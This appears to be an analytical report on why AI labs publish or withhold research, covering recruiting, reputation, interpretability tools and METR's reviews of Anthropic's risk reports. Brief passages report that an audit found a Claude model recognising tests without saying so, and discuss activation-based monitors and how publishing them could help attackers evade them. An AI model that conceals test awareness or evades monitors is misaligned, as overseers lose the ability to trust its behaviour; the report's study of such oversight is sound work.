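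We can't test the second explanation properly because we don't know enough about what labs use. Red Hat's results suggest that Google might have had little use for TurboQuant, while AMD's suggest that it could be valuable for some of Google's work. But Google runs its models largely on TPUs, which neither company tested. The pattern in what labs withheld is clearer, since Meta and OpenAI both kept back the part most closely connected to a product they were selling or promoting. Meta published ScaleRL but not Muse Spark's recipe, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss architecture but not the reinforcement learning methods that gpt-oss shared with o3.

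The compute explanation fails because a discovery that is expensive to make can be cheap to use. Few universities could afford the ScaleRL experiments, but anyone can copy the recommended settings for free. Khatri and colleagues presented their work partly as a way to help academics, who can't afford to test every method in a long run. Large companies do benefit more from knowing where performance levels off. TurboQuant doesn't favor them in this way, since the people who most need to save memory may be those with small machines. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80 GB processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

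TPU Sync is the clearest case of a lab publishing to help its own business. The library is for Google's chips, which the company rents to customers. *Enterprise-Grade Precision for Long-Context Multimodal Embedding Inference on Cloud TPU* explains how Google's engineers also optimised a competitor's models for these chips, Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding models. This makes sense if Google wants cloud customers whichever model they choose.

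The same motive explains TurboQuant less well. Google advertised TurboQuant's speed on Nvidia's chips, and AMD then adapted it to AMD's own chips. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for releasing gpt-oss. It made the models compatible with its paid service's programming interface, so developers who start with the free models can switch to the paid ones without rewriting much of their software.

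No direct evidence shows that authors pressed for publication in any of these cases, but the author lists suggest that some may have. Six of the ScaleRL paper's nine authors gave no current affiliation with Meta, though five of those six had done the work there. Some were probably visiting students, who need publications for their careers. The TurboQuant paper had a co-author at New York University. Academics have little reason to join a project whose results they can't publish, so a lab that wants their help may have to agree to publication before anyone knows how valuable the results will be.

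The Google papers are not independent evidence, however. Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, co-wrote the papers on TurboQuant, Titans and Nested Learning, so they may reflect how one part of Google works. The publication rules that scientists complained about in 2025 were Google DeepMind's. DeepMind is a separate organisation within the company, although one of TurboQuant's authors works there.

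ScaleRL fits best with researchers' wish to publish, gpt-oss with the low value of older knowledge, and TPU Sync with the sale of computing. TurboQuant fits several explanations about equally well. Knowing whether Gemini used it in April 2025 would help a lot in choosing between them. If it did, Google was willing to share a method that was saving it money at the time, which would be a counterexample to the idea that labs publish only what they don't use.

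### Do outside improvements come back to the lab?

A lab might also publish capabilities research because it expects outsiders to improve its models. The best evidence would be a case where a lab published a method, outsiders improved it, and the lab used the improved version in its own products. The evidence would be even stronger if the lab had said beforehand that it expected this.

Labs benefit from other people's published work, but that doesn't give them a reason to publish their own. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with FlashAttention, an efficiency method that began at Stanford, and used a method called YaRN to extend the amount of text the models could handle. Meta's researchers used MiniMax's ideas in ScaleRL, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have published many efficiency methods that American labs can adopt. OpenAI could have used YaRN even if it had never published anything itself.

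Openness can also benefit a competitor. Researchers outside the frontier labs developed YaRN and tested it on Meta's Llama models. By releasing those weights, Meta helped produce a method that OpenAI later used. Meta could use YaRN too, but an improvement that every lab gets doesn't give any of them a lead.

Triton, a programming language for writing fast code for graphics processors, comes closest to showing a lab benefiting from outside work on something it shared. OpenAI released it in 2021, and engineers at other companies, including Nvidia and AMD, have since worked on it. OpenAI later used Triton code to train gpt-oss. This is good evidence that OpenAI benefits from sharing a tool, but weaker evidence that labs benefit from publishing research findings, because a lab can share a programming language without revealing anything it has learned about training models.

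TurboQuant may have started a similar process. Kurtić and colleagues gave Google a free, demanding test of its method and found that the 3-bit version failed on tasks that Google's announcement hadn't covered. AMD worked out how to run the method efficiently on different hardware. Google can use all of this work and doesn't have to say so, which means that such improvements may reach closed models more often than the few known examples suggest.

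Meta has had the most opportunity to learn what outside improvements are worth. It released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, and many people modified them. It then withheld the weights and training methods of a later model, Muse Spark. This suggests that the improvements to Llama were worth less to Meta than secrecy, although Meta had also reorganised its AI work and may have stopped for other reasons.

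## What do recruiting and reputation add to the case for publishing?

A lab can gain from publishing a paper that doesn't help its products. Publishing may help the lab hire, because many researchers want to work where they can publish, or it may improve the company's standing with customers, investors, governments or other scientists. Economists have studied the hiring benefit by looking at how much pay scientists will give up for the right to publish.

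### What scientists give up to publish

Comparing salaries at companies that allow publishing with salaries at companies that forbid it understates the pay scientists give up to publish if the more open companies also hire better scientists. Suppose a strong scientist earns $120,000 and an average one $100,000 where nobody may publish, and both would accept $10,000 less for permission to publish. If the open companies hire only strong scientists and the secretive ones only average scientists, the open companies pay $110,000 and the secretive ones $100,000. Permission to publish would then appear to raise salaries by $10,000, although it lowers each scientist's salary by that amount.

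In 2004 the economist Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who each had several job offers. He compared the offers made to each biologist, so differences in ability couldn't explain differences in pay. Jobs with more room for science, such as permission to publish, paid less. This was still true when he left out offers from universities, but the pattern appeared only when he compared offers to the same person.

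An average discount can hide large differences between people. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would hardly give up publishing for any amount of pay. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay.

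In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach also asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing rules. Some seemed to consider publishing a burden. A company could therefore keep its research secret quite cheaply by hiring people who don't mind the secrecy.

The problem with this strategy is that better scientists tend to care more about publishing. In the 2014 survey, people who thought highly of their own ability, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. They also cost more to hire even when they could publish. Sauermann and Roach concluded that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

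The extra pay scientists want in exchange for not publishing also depends on why they want to publish. *The Price of Silence* found that those who valued papers mainly as a way to get better jobs asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This makes sense because a higher salary now can make up for losing better job offers later, but not for knowledge that never becomes public.

### How hiring affects what AI companies publish

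Publishing helps AI researchers get hired. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Those who moved then published less. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year as a result, and another 2,000 in the rest of computer science.

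A good paper may persuade outsiders to apply to a lab, but it also shows rivals which of the lab's researchers to poach. When deciding whether to publish a finding, a lab may therefore have to consider the risk of losing its author as well as the competitive loss from sharing it.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers. After moving permanently from a university to a company, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. Their earnings rose 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

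The 63% doesn't measure what companies pay researchers for not publishing, because a company may also pay more when it makes more money from the researcher's work, or when the job has longer hours and less security. Stern handled this better by comparing offers from several companies to the same person. Some researchers also publish less because they have stopped doing research, not because an employer blocked their papers.

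Even so, the gap between the two sectors in papers per researcher has grown. In 2001 companies employed 48% of AI researchers and produced roughly 27% of AI papers. By 2019 they employed 68% but produced only about 32%. These shares imply that the average company researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic in 2001 and 22% as many in 2019.

When companies publish to attract recruits, they seem to give away little of commercial value. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million company publications. He found that companies published more AI papers when they were trying harder to hire, mostly in the fields where they needed people. To separate cause from effect, he used differences in how exposed companies were to AI, which should affect their publishing only through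 their demand for AI researchers. He also used machine learning to assess the papers' commercial value, and found that companies published the less valuable ones.

Suppose a lab has two findings that would each bring a recruiting benefit of 10, with competitive losses of 3 and 30. It publishes the first and withholds the second. If it needs researchers more urgently and the benefit doubles to 20, it still publishes only the first. The increase would change the decision only for findings with losses between 10 and 20. Recruiting can therefore explain why a lab publishes many papers without explaining why it would publish its best training recipe.

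### Why researchers left DeepMind

Google DeepMind's stricter rules on publishing should have made it easier to see how much researchers care about it. Some clearly objected, and one former researcher told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

Many prominent people then left, but they or their colleagues mostly gave other reasons. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in a single week in June 2026. Shazeer had co-written the Transformer paper and helped lead Gemini. Jumper had won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

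The three current employees and one former employee who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in a company before it went public. They also described burnout, with one engineer working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Nolan does not report any of them mentioning publication limits, but does describe the embargo in another article on DeepMind's loss of staff.

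These researchers also moved to companies that publish far fewer papers than Google. Google's size may explain the difference, but nobody would choose OpenAI over Google mainly for its reputation as a publisher.

DeepMind's staff sometimes resign over principle. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, resigned in June because of a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. If publication limits had caused similar anger, we might expect a similarly public resignation over them.

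But famous researchers are a poor sample for this question, because someone like Jumper can get a job without another paper. A 27-year-old with three papers might need a fourth, and newspapers wouldn't usually report it if that person left for a university or turned down an offer from DeepMind.

### Has money replaced publication?

According to Semafor, the papers that academics wrote after moving to industry used to feed back into university research. Companies have weakened their promise of openness since ChatGPT, but their pay for top researchers had already risen sharply. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

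At such salaries, Stern's discount matters less if researchers want a fixed sum to give up publishing than if they want a share of their pay. Suppose a researcher wants an extra $50,000. That is 50% of a biologist's $100,000 salary but only 2.6% of $1.94 million. If the researcher wants 20% more instead, the amount at the higher salary is $388,000. The $50,000 and the 20% are hypothetical and don't come from a survey of AI researchers.

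Paying 50 top researchers an extra 20% to keep quiet would cost a lab about $19 million a year. Amodei said that some secrets were worth $100 million, so a lab that believed him would rather pay the researchers than publish even one such secret. But if revealing a finding would cost the lab $100,000 in lost competitive advantage, publishing it would be much cheaper than raising everyone's salary. It makes sense for a lab to let researchers publish the findings that would cost it little to reveal and pay them to keep quiet about the rest, which fits Ahmed's results.

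OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited top scientists while publishing few papers. This may not contradict Sauermann and Roach's conclusion, because both labs still publish and some of their papers are highly cited. xAI is a better test because it publishes so little research, yet it still employs enough engineers to train large models. Those engineers may never have wanted to publish, in which case xAI didn't have to pay them extra to accept not publishing.

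Labs can also offer researchers access to unreleased models, which neither money nor a publication record provides. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, argues that researchers inside AI companies have a large advantage because they can use models and tools that nobody else has. Someone who wants to solve a famous problem might accept strict publishing rules in exchange for that access. Secrecy then helps recruiting, since the access is only special while the models remain unreleased.

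Some new companies have nevertheless tried to attract people by being open. When OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, the company wrote in its announcement that "science is better when shared". It planned to publish papers, code and technical blog posts frequently, and it invited job applications on the same page. Openness wasn't enough to keep two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who returned to OpenAI in January 2026, though they could have had many reasons for leaving.

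Labs may still make exceptions for a few stars if they believe that one genius can do the work of ten ordinary engineers. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* criticises this belief, to which it attributes the industry's "astronomical salaries", and argues that science depends on teams. So money has probably replaced publication for many employees and for the most valuable findings, but the evidence doesn't show that researchers have stopped caring about publishing. The best test would be to repeat Stern's study with people choosing between offers from AI labs.

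### Whom a lab is trying to impress

Reputation is harder to value because a lab's audiences want different things. Customers want a reliable product, investors want future profits, regulators want to know about harm, and other scientists want enough detail to judge a result.

Judging by its choice of words, OpenAI seems to address these audiences differently. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found a form of the word "ethics" in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%) that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote, but in only 3.8% of the company's web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most were collaborations with outsiders. The comparison is rough because research papers are usually much longer than web articles, so they are more likely to contain any given word. OpenAI could also discuss ethics at length but call it safety.

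Anthropic's S-1 presents safety as a draw for business customers. A bank that builds a model into its software is responsible for what the model does, so it may well prefer a supplier that has tested for bad behaviour and published the results. Investors might then see the published tests as a reason to expect more sales.

If Anthropic is right about why customers choose it, it can earn money from publishing safety research, so we can't treat that research as a pure sacrifice for the public good. This doesn't make the research wrong or the researchers insincere. But the S-1 is a document for selling shares, and Anthropic's view of its customers' reasons is weaker evidence than a survey of customers would be.

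The same reputation can put off other customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. Google's staff revolted after it accepted a Pentagon deal. Anthropic's refusal may have helped it recruit from DeepMind, though none of the people who moved is reported to have said so.

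### Mathematics as an advertisement

A mathematical result can impress almost all of these audiences without revealing anything about how a lab trained its model. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This famous conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to move points in space. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points end up in the same place.

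Alpöge's map sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to $(u, v, w)$, where

$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\
v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\
w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere. But $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ both map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, as anyone can check by hand, so the conjecture is false.

Hammersley notes that Alpöge announced this in a tweet instead of a paper. The tweet had more than 39 million views by July 27. Mathematicians had confirmed the result within a day, without needing to trust Anthropic or know anything about its model. Competitors learned that a language model could help find such a result, but not how to build such a model. In terms of the earlier model, $B$ was very large and $L$ was probably close to zero.

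OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

The results were public, but OpenAI withheld the details of how it trained the model. A mathematician can follow a proof without those details, but someone who wants to know why this model succeeded where others failed needs them.

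Outsiders know roughly how often the model failed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made some progress on about 9% of them. Without the figure of 4,000, readers might have guessed that the model could solve almost anything.

The withdrawals show that releasing results to scientists differs from advertising to customers, because scientists look for mistakes. OpenAI had to admit one within a day. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Mistakes in the other 400 or so may take much longer to find, because a person has to read each argument.

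### How concern for reputation biases the record

A lab that publishes to look good has less reason to publish results that make it look bad. Suppose its benefit from publishing result $i$ is $R + aq_i$. Here $R$ is the benefit that any paper brings, $q_i$ is how good the result makes the company look (negative if it looks bad), and $a$ is how much the company cares. It publishes when

$$R + aq_i > L_i$$

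Suppose the true results are spread evenly from $-5$ to $5$, with $R = 2$, $a = 1$ and $L = 1$. The lab then publishes every result above $-1$. The published results average 2, although all the results together average 0, and this can happen without a false statement in any paper.

The lab in this example withholds 40% of its results, but it would publish all of them if it didn't care about its image ($a = 0$). Publishing the withheld papers would have caused no greater competitive loss than publishing the others, so an outsider would be wrong to take them for trade secrets. DeepMind's reluctance to publish comparisons that made Gemini look bad may be a real example of a lab withholding results to protect its image.

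A dispute in 2025 about OpenAI's economic research raised the same problem. WIRED reported in December that, according to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might cause. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.

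Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. He argued that OpenAI was responsible for the outcomes because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous and pointed out that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and expanded its economic research.

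Kwon's argument supports doing more than research, but it doesn't justify withholding research that already exists. However, the evidence that OpenAI withheld anything is testimony from people who disagreed with its direction. A team can write fewer papers about job losses because managers discourage them or because it has moved on to other questions. Outsiders would need to see the papers or proposals that OpenAI rejected to know which explanation is right.

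Other technology companies offer some better-documented cases. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe internal documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual reality products, and had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models. Google said at the time that she had resigned.

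A company can also be selective about which solutions it reports. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. But Facebook had acted during a surge in hate speech in 2020, which later subsided on all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of an attempt that had failed or made things worse. If a company tries 20 useless remedies and tests each at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect one to appear to work by chance, and someone who reads only about that one can't tell that it's useless.

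The choice of statistical standard matters too. Meta researchers accepted a $p$-value below 0.1 as evidence that its platform improved well-being. (A $p$-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no effect.) Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of things they tested. One found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a $p$-value of 0.015. The correction raised that to 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant. It would have counted as an effect by the standard of the well-being study.

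The election researchers followed good practice by correcting for many tests. But a reader who compares the two studies may conclude that the benefits are better established than the harms, when part of the difference comes from the studies' different standards. These examples alone don't show that Meta planned the different standards, since the teams may have had different habits.

AI labs publish some results that make them look bad, as Anthropic did with its model's handling of conversations about self-harm. But users and journalists could have discovered the problem once the model was available, so Anthropic had less to gain from hiding it. Admitting a fault can also make a company's other claims more believable. We should expect the strongest bias toward favorable results in research that only the lab can do, such as studies of its private usage records or unreleased models, especially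 if the lab limits what outside evaluators can test.

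## Why is safety and interpretability research released more freely?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains how the company decides what to publish. It came out in March, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and divides Anthropic's research into three kinds. Capabilities research includes efficiency methods and improvements to reinforcement learning. "Alignment capabilities" research looks for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work, and includes interpretability.

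Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research useful to the field, but it did not promise to publish all of its non-capabilities research.

Anthropic's stated reason is safety, but a company that cared only about profit could also withhold research on efficiency and reinforcement learning, because those are the topics its rivals would most like to read about. One early decision suggests that Anthropic's concern for safety was sincere. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up a chance to reach the market before ChatGPT.

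Some critics think this restraint didn't last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later released models it described as pushing it. Whatever a lab leaves out of its papers, it gives rivals a target to match when it sells one of the world's best models.

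OpenAI's closest equivalent is the forecast in its 2018 charter that it would publish less in general but share more safety research. Google DeepMind's 2025 publication limits affected at least one piece of safety work, according to an employee who told the *Financial Times* that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. But eight months after the newspaper reported those limits, DeepMind's interpretability team published a long account of its strategy, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It explained that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chose problems where it could measure its progress. DeepMind would probably not have let the team explain its plans to competitors if it had considered interpretability strategically sensitive.

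### Four explanations

A lab might publish safety research because it gains when its rivals are safer. An accident at one company could bring new restrictions on all of them. Suppose a serious accident at any lab would cost Anthropic $20 billion. A paper that reduced a rival's chance of such an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth $20 million to Anthropic. If this is the main motive, we would expect labs to release their methods in a form rivals can use, including code, and to share them privately even when nobody will get credit.

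Dario Amodei has long described Anthropic's strategy in similar terms, as a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that showing how to build AI responsibly raises standards across the industry. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, notes on the 2023 policy, Matuschak asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

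Labs may instead release safety research more freely because it has little competitive value. If so, they would likely publish less of it as it becomes useful in products.

A third possibility is that publishing earns the trust of customers and governments. A lab with this motive would care more about publishing conclusions than code, and would mostly admit faults that outsiders were likely to discover.

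Finally, a law or an earlier commitment may require labs to publish. In that case, we would expect the documents to appear on schedule, contain roughly the minimum required, and change when the rules change.

### What the interpretability teams released

Anthropic published one of its most practical interpretability tools in May 2026. At each step, a language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which people can't read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate these lists into English and back:

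$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

The first copy turns the activation $h$ into a description. The second receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, producing $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, so the description has to carry the information that was in $h$. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the researchers checked them with other methods. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had identified a situation as a test without mentioning it.

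Anthropic released the training code and finished translators for several popular open models, but didn't announce one for Claude. Both halves of a translator start as copies of the model being studied, so publishing Claude's would come close to publishing Claude's weights. The omission is therefore evidence that Anthropic values its weights, but very little evidence of how it values interpretability.

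A second tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. For each position $i$ in a text, a table called the Jacobian, $J_i$, records how small changes in the activation there would affect later results. The original lens averages these tables with equal weights:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i$$

Some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that sorts the activations into clusters and fits one table $\bar{J}_k$ to each:

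$$J^{++} = \sum_k w_k \bar{J}_k$$

The weights $w_k$ are learned, and mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the lenses and an online demonstration on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also built in an improvement called the R-lens, which had appeared on the forum LessWrong after Anthropic published the original method. If the R-lens came from outside the company, then outsiders improved a method Anthropic had published, and Anthropic used the improvement within months. Clear examples of this are hard to find in capabilities research.

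Anthropic also publishes interpretability results that it considers too minor for a paper. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the June edition of the same series, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret. They averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation instead of analysing every token. A Claude model judged the new features a better description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were less accurate than per-token features at identifying a particular turn from ten (74% against 95%). Anthropic asked readers to treat such results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If a result takes only a day to write up, even a small benefit can justify publishing it.

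The last two projects came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to spend a few months on safety projects meant to produce public work. Both used open models in their published experiments. Projects planned this way contain few secrets, so publishing them is weaker evidence of Anthropic's priorities than releasing a method developed on Claude.

No law required any of these releases. Trust explains them only partly, because few customers or officials would read the code. The other two explanations fit better.

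Some evidence suggests that rivals do pay attention. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing his team's new strategy, DeepMind's Neel Nanda named as an influence Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from both companies, as well as from universities and nonprofits. This shows that publishing can help rivals with safety, but a lab wouldn't let its staff write a paper with a competitor's if it thought the subject gave it an important lead. Joint authorship therefore fits the second explanation about as well as the first.

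Until recently it was hard to separate the two, because interpretability had few practical uses. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work likely to matter within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

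Interpretability tools now work better than they did, so Anthropic has more reason to share them if it wants rivals to be safer. If it published its earlier research mainly because the work was commercially useless, we should expect it to withhold the best new tools. But a lab could also withhold a production monitor because publishing it would help attackers evade it. We could distinguish this motive from a commercial one by whether Anthropic offered the monitor privately to OpenAI and Google.

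### Do interpretability papers also speed up capabilities?

Someone who understands why a model works may be able to build a better one. The best example started with a 2022 Anthropic paper on induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier point where the text was similar and copy what came next. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere then used this kind of copying as a quick test for new architectures, which helped them design Hyena, published in 2023. Hyena replaces the Transformer's comparisons between all pairs of positions with an operation that needs less computation. It matched a Transformer's quality with about 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

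Amodei estimated that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% saving equals about two months of progress. But the Hyena researchers used small models, and no frontier lab is known to have replaced the Transformer with Hyena in its main product. The researchers also took only the test from interpretability work and had to invent the architecture themselves.

The best example on the other side is the sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used in 2024 to search for concepts inside their models. DeepMind released free tools based on it for its Gemma models. In March 2025 DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made them a lower priority. The three labs had published a great deal about the method, but if it couldn't beat a simple alternative at a safety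 task, it probably didn't improve anyone's training recipe much.

This argument gets weaker as interpretability improves. Lindsey's team now tries to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and predict how training will affect a model. A tool that could trace unwanted behaviour to the data that caused it would help a lab make its model more useful as well as safer, and a rival could use it to do the same.

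Labs publish interpretability research despite this risk, so they presumably expect to gain more than they lose. Anthropic also says it withholds work that would speed up capabilities, even if publishing it would benefit the company. So its staff must have judged that the interpretability papers it published wouldn't speed up capabilities much, or that the gain in safety outweighed any speedup. The researchers who make such judgements often want to publish, which may make them optimistic.

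Anthropic seems to share research that examines finished models more freely than research on how to train them, even when both are meant to improve safety. In 2023 it accepted that safety research can be commercially valuable, and defended reinforcement learning from human feedback as real safety research although the technique also made models more profitable. In 2022 it had published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model helps train itself by criticising its own answers against written principles. But Anthropic had no product for sale then, and a similar advance today would be part of Claude's training recipe, which the company mostly keeps secret.

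### What Anthropic let METR publish

Labs also control what some outsiders can publish about them. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the two most recent reviews allow an unusually good comparison.

The first, from October 2026, assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small wording changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report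 also gave METR a worse impression of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did.

The second, from November, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered.

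Anthropic let the same evaluator criticise its safety case in full in the October review, then removed most of the important evidence about the speed of its research. We would expect this if Anthropic mainly feared competitive loss, because a lab that mainly feared embarrassment would have cut the October review instead.

But the two cases also differ in how much confidential information METR saw, which left more to redact in November. METR based the October review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and could write it without including the examples Anthropic wanted to keep private. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, looking at benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talking to researchers.

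Other METR reviews suggest that the subject matters as well as the level of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few cases noted in the text. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claims about automated research, partly because those claims relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic seems willing to let METR say publicly that Anthropic's arguments are poor.

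One omission from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is harder to explain by competition. The public version reported that AI had greatly increased research speed, though it had not doubled it. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. Learning that the number was 1.97 rather than, say, 1.5 would hardly help a rival build a better model, but it would have given readers of the public report a different idea of how fast Anthropic was moving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk was low but that Anthropic's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

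In late November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

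White gave a commercial reason and one that could also be about safety, since Anthropic's 2023 policy was to avoid speeding up the field. These reasons explain why Anthropic would keep the evidence from OpenAI, but not fully why it wouldn't show it in confidence to members of Parliament, who don't train models. Anthropic may have worried about leaks.

### Rules for evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Two people familiar with the talks then told Reuters that until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One of the two people said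 that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

The labs worried most about evaluators working inside the company who might take its secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two labs at once. Both ideas fit the stated fear, and a lab that only wanted to hide embarrassing findings would have no particular reason to care whether an evaluator also worked for a competitor.

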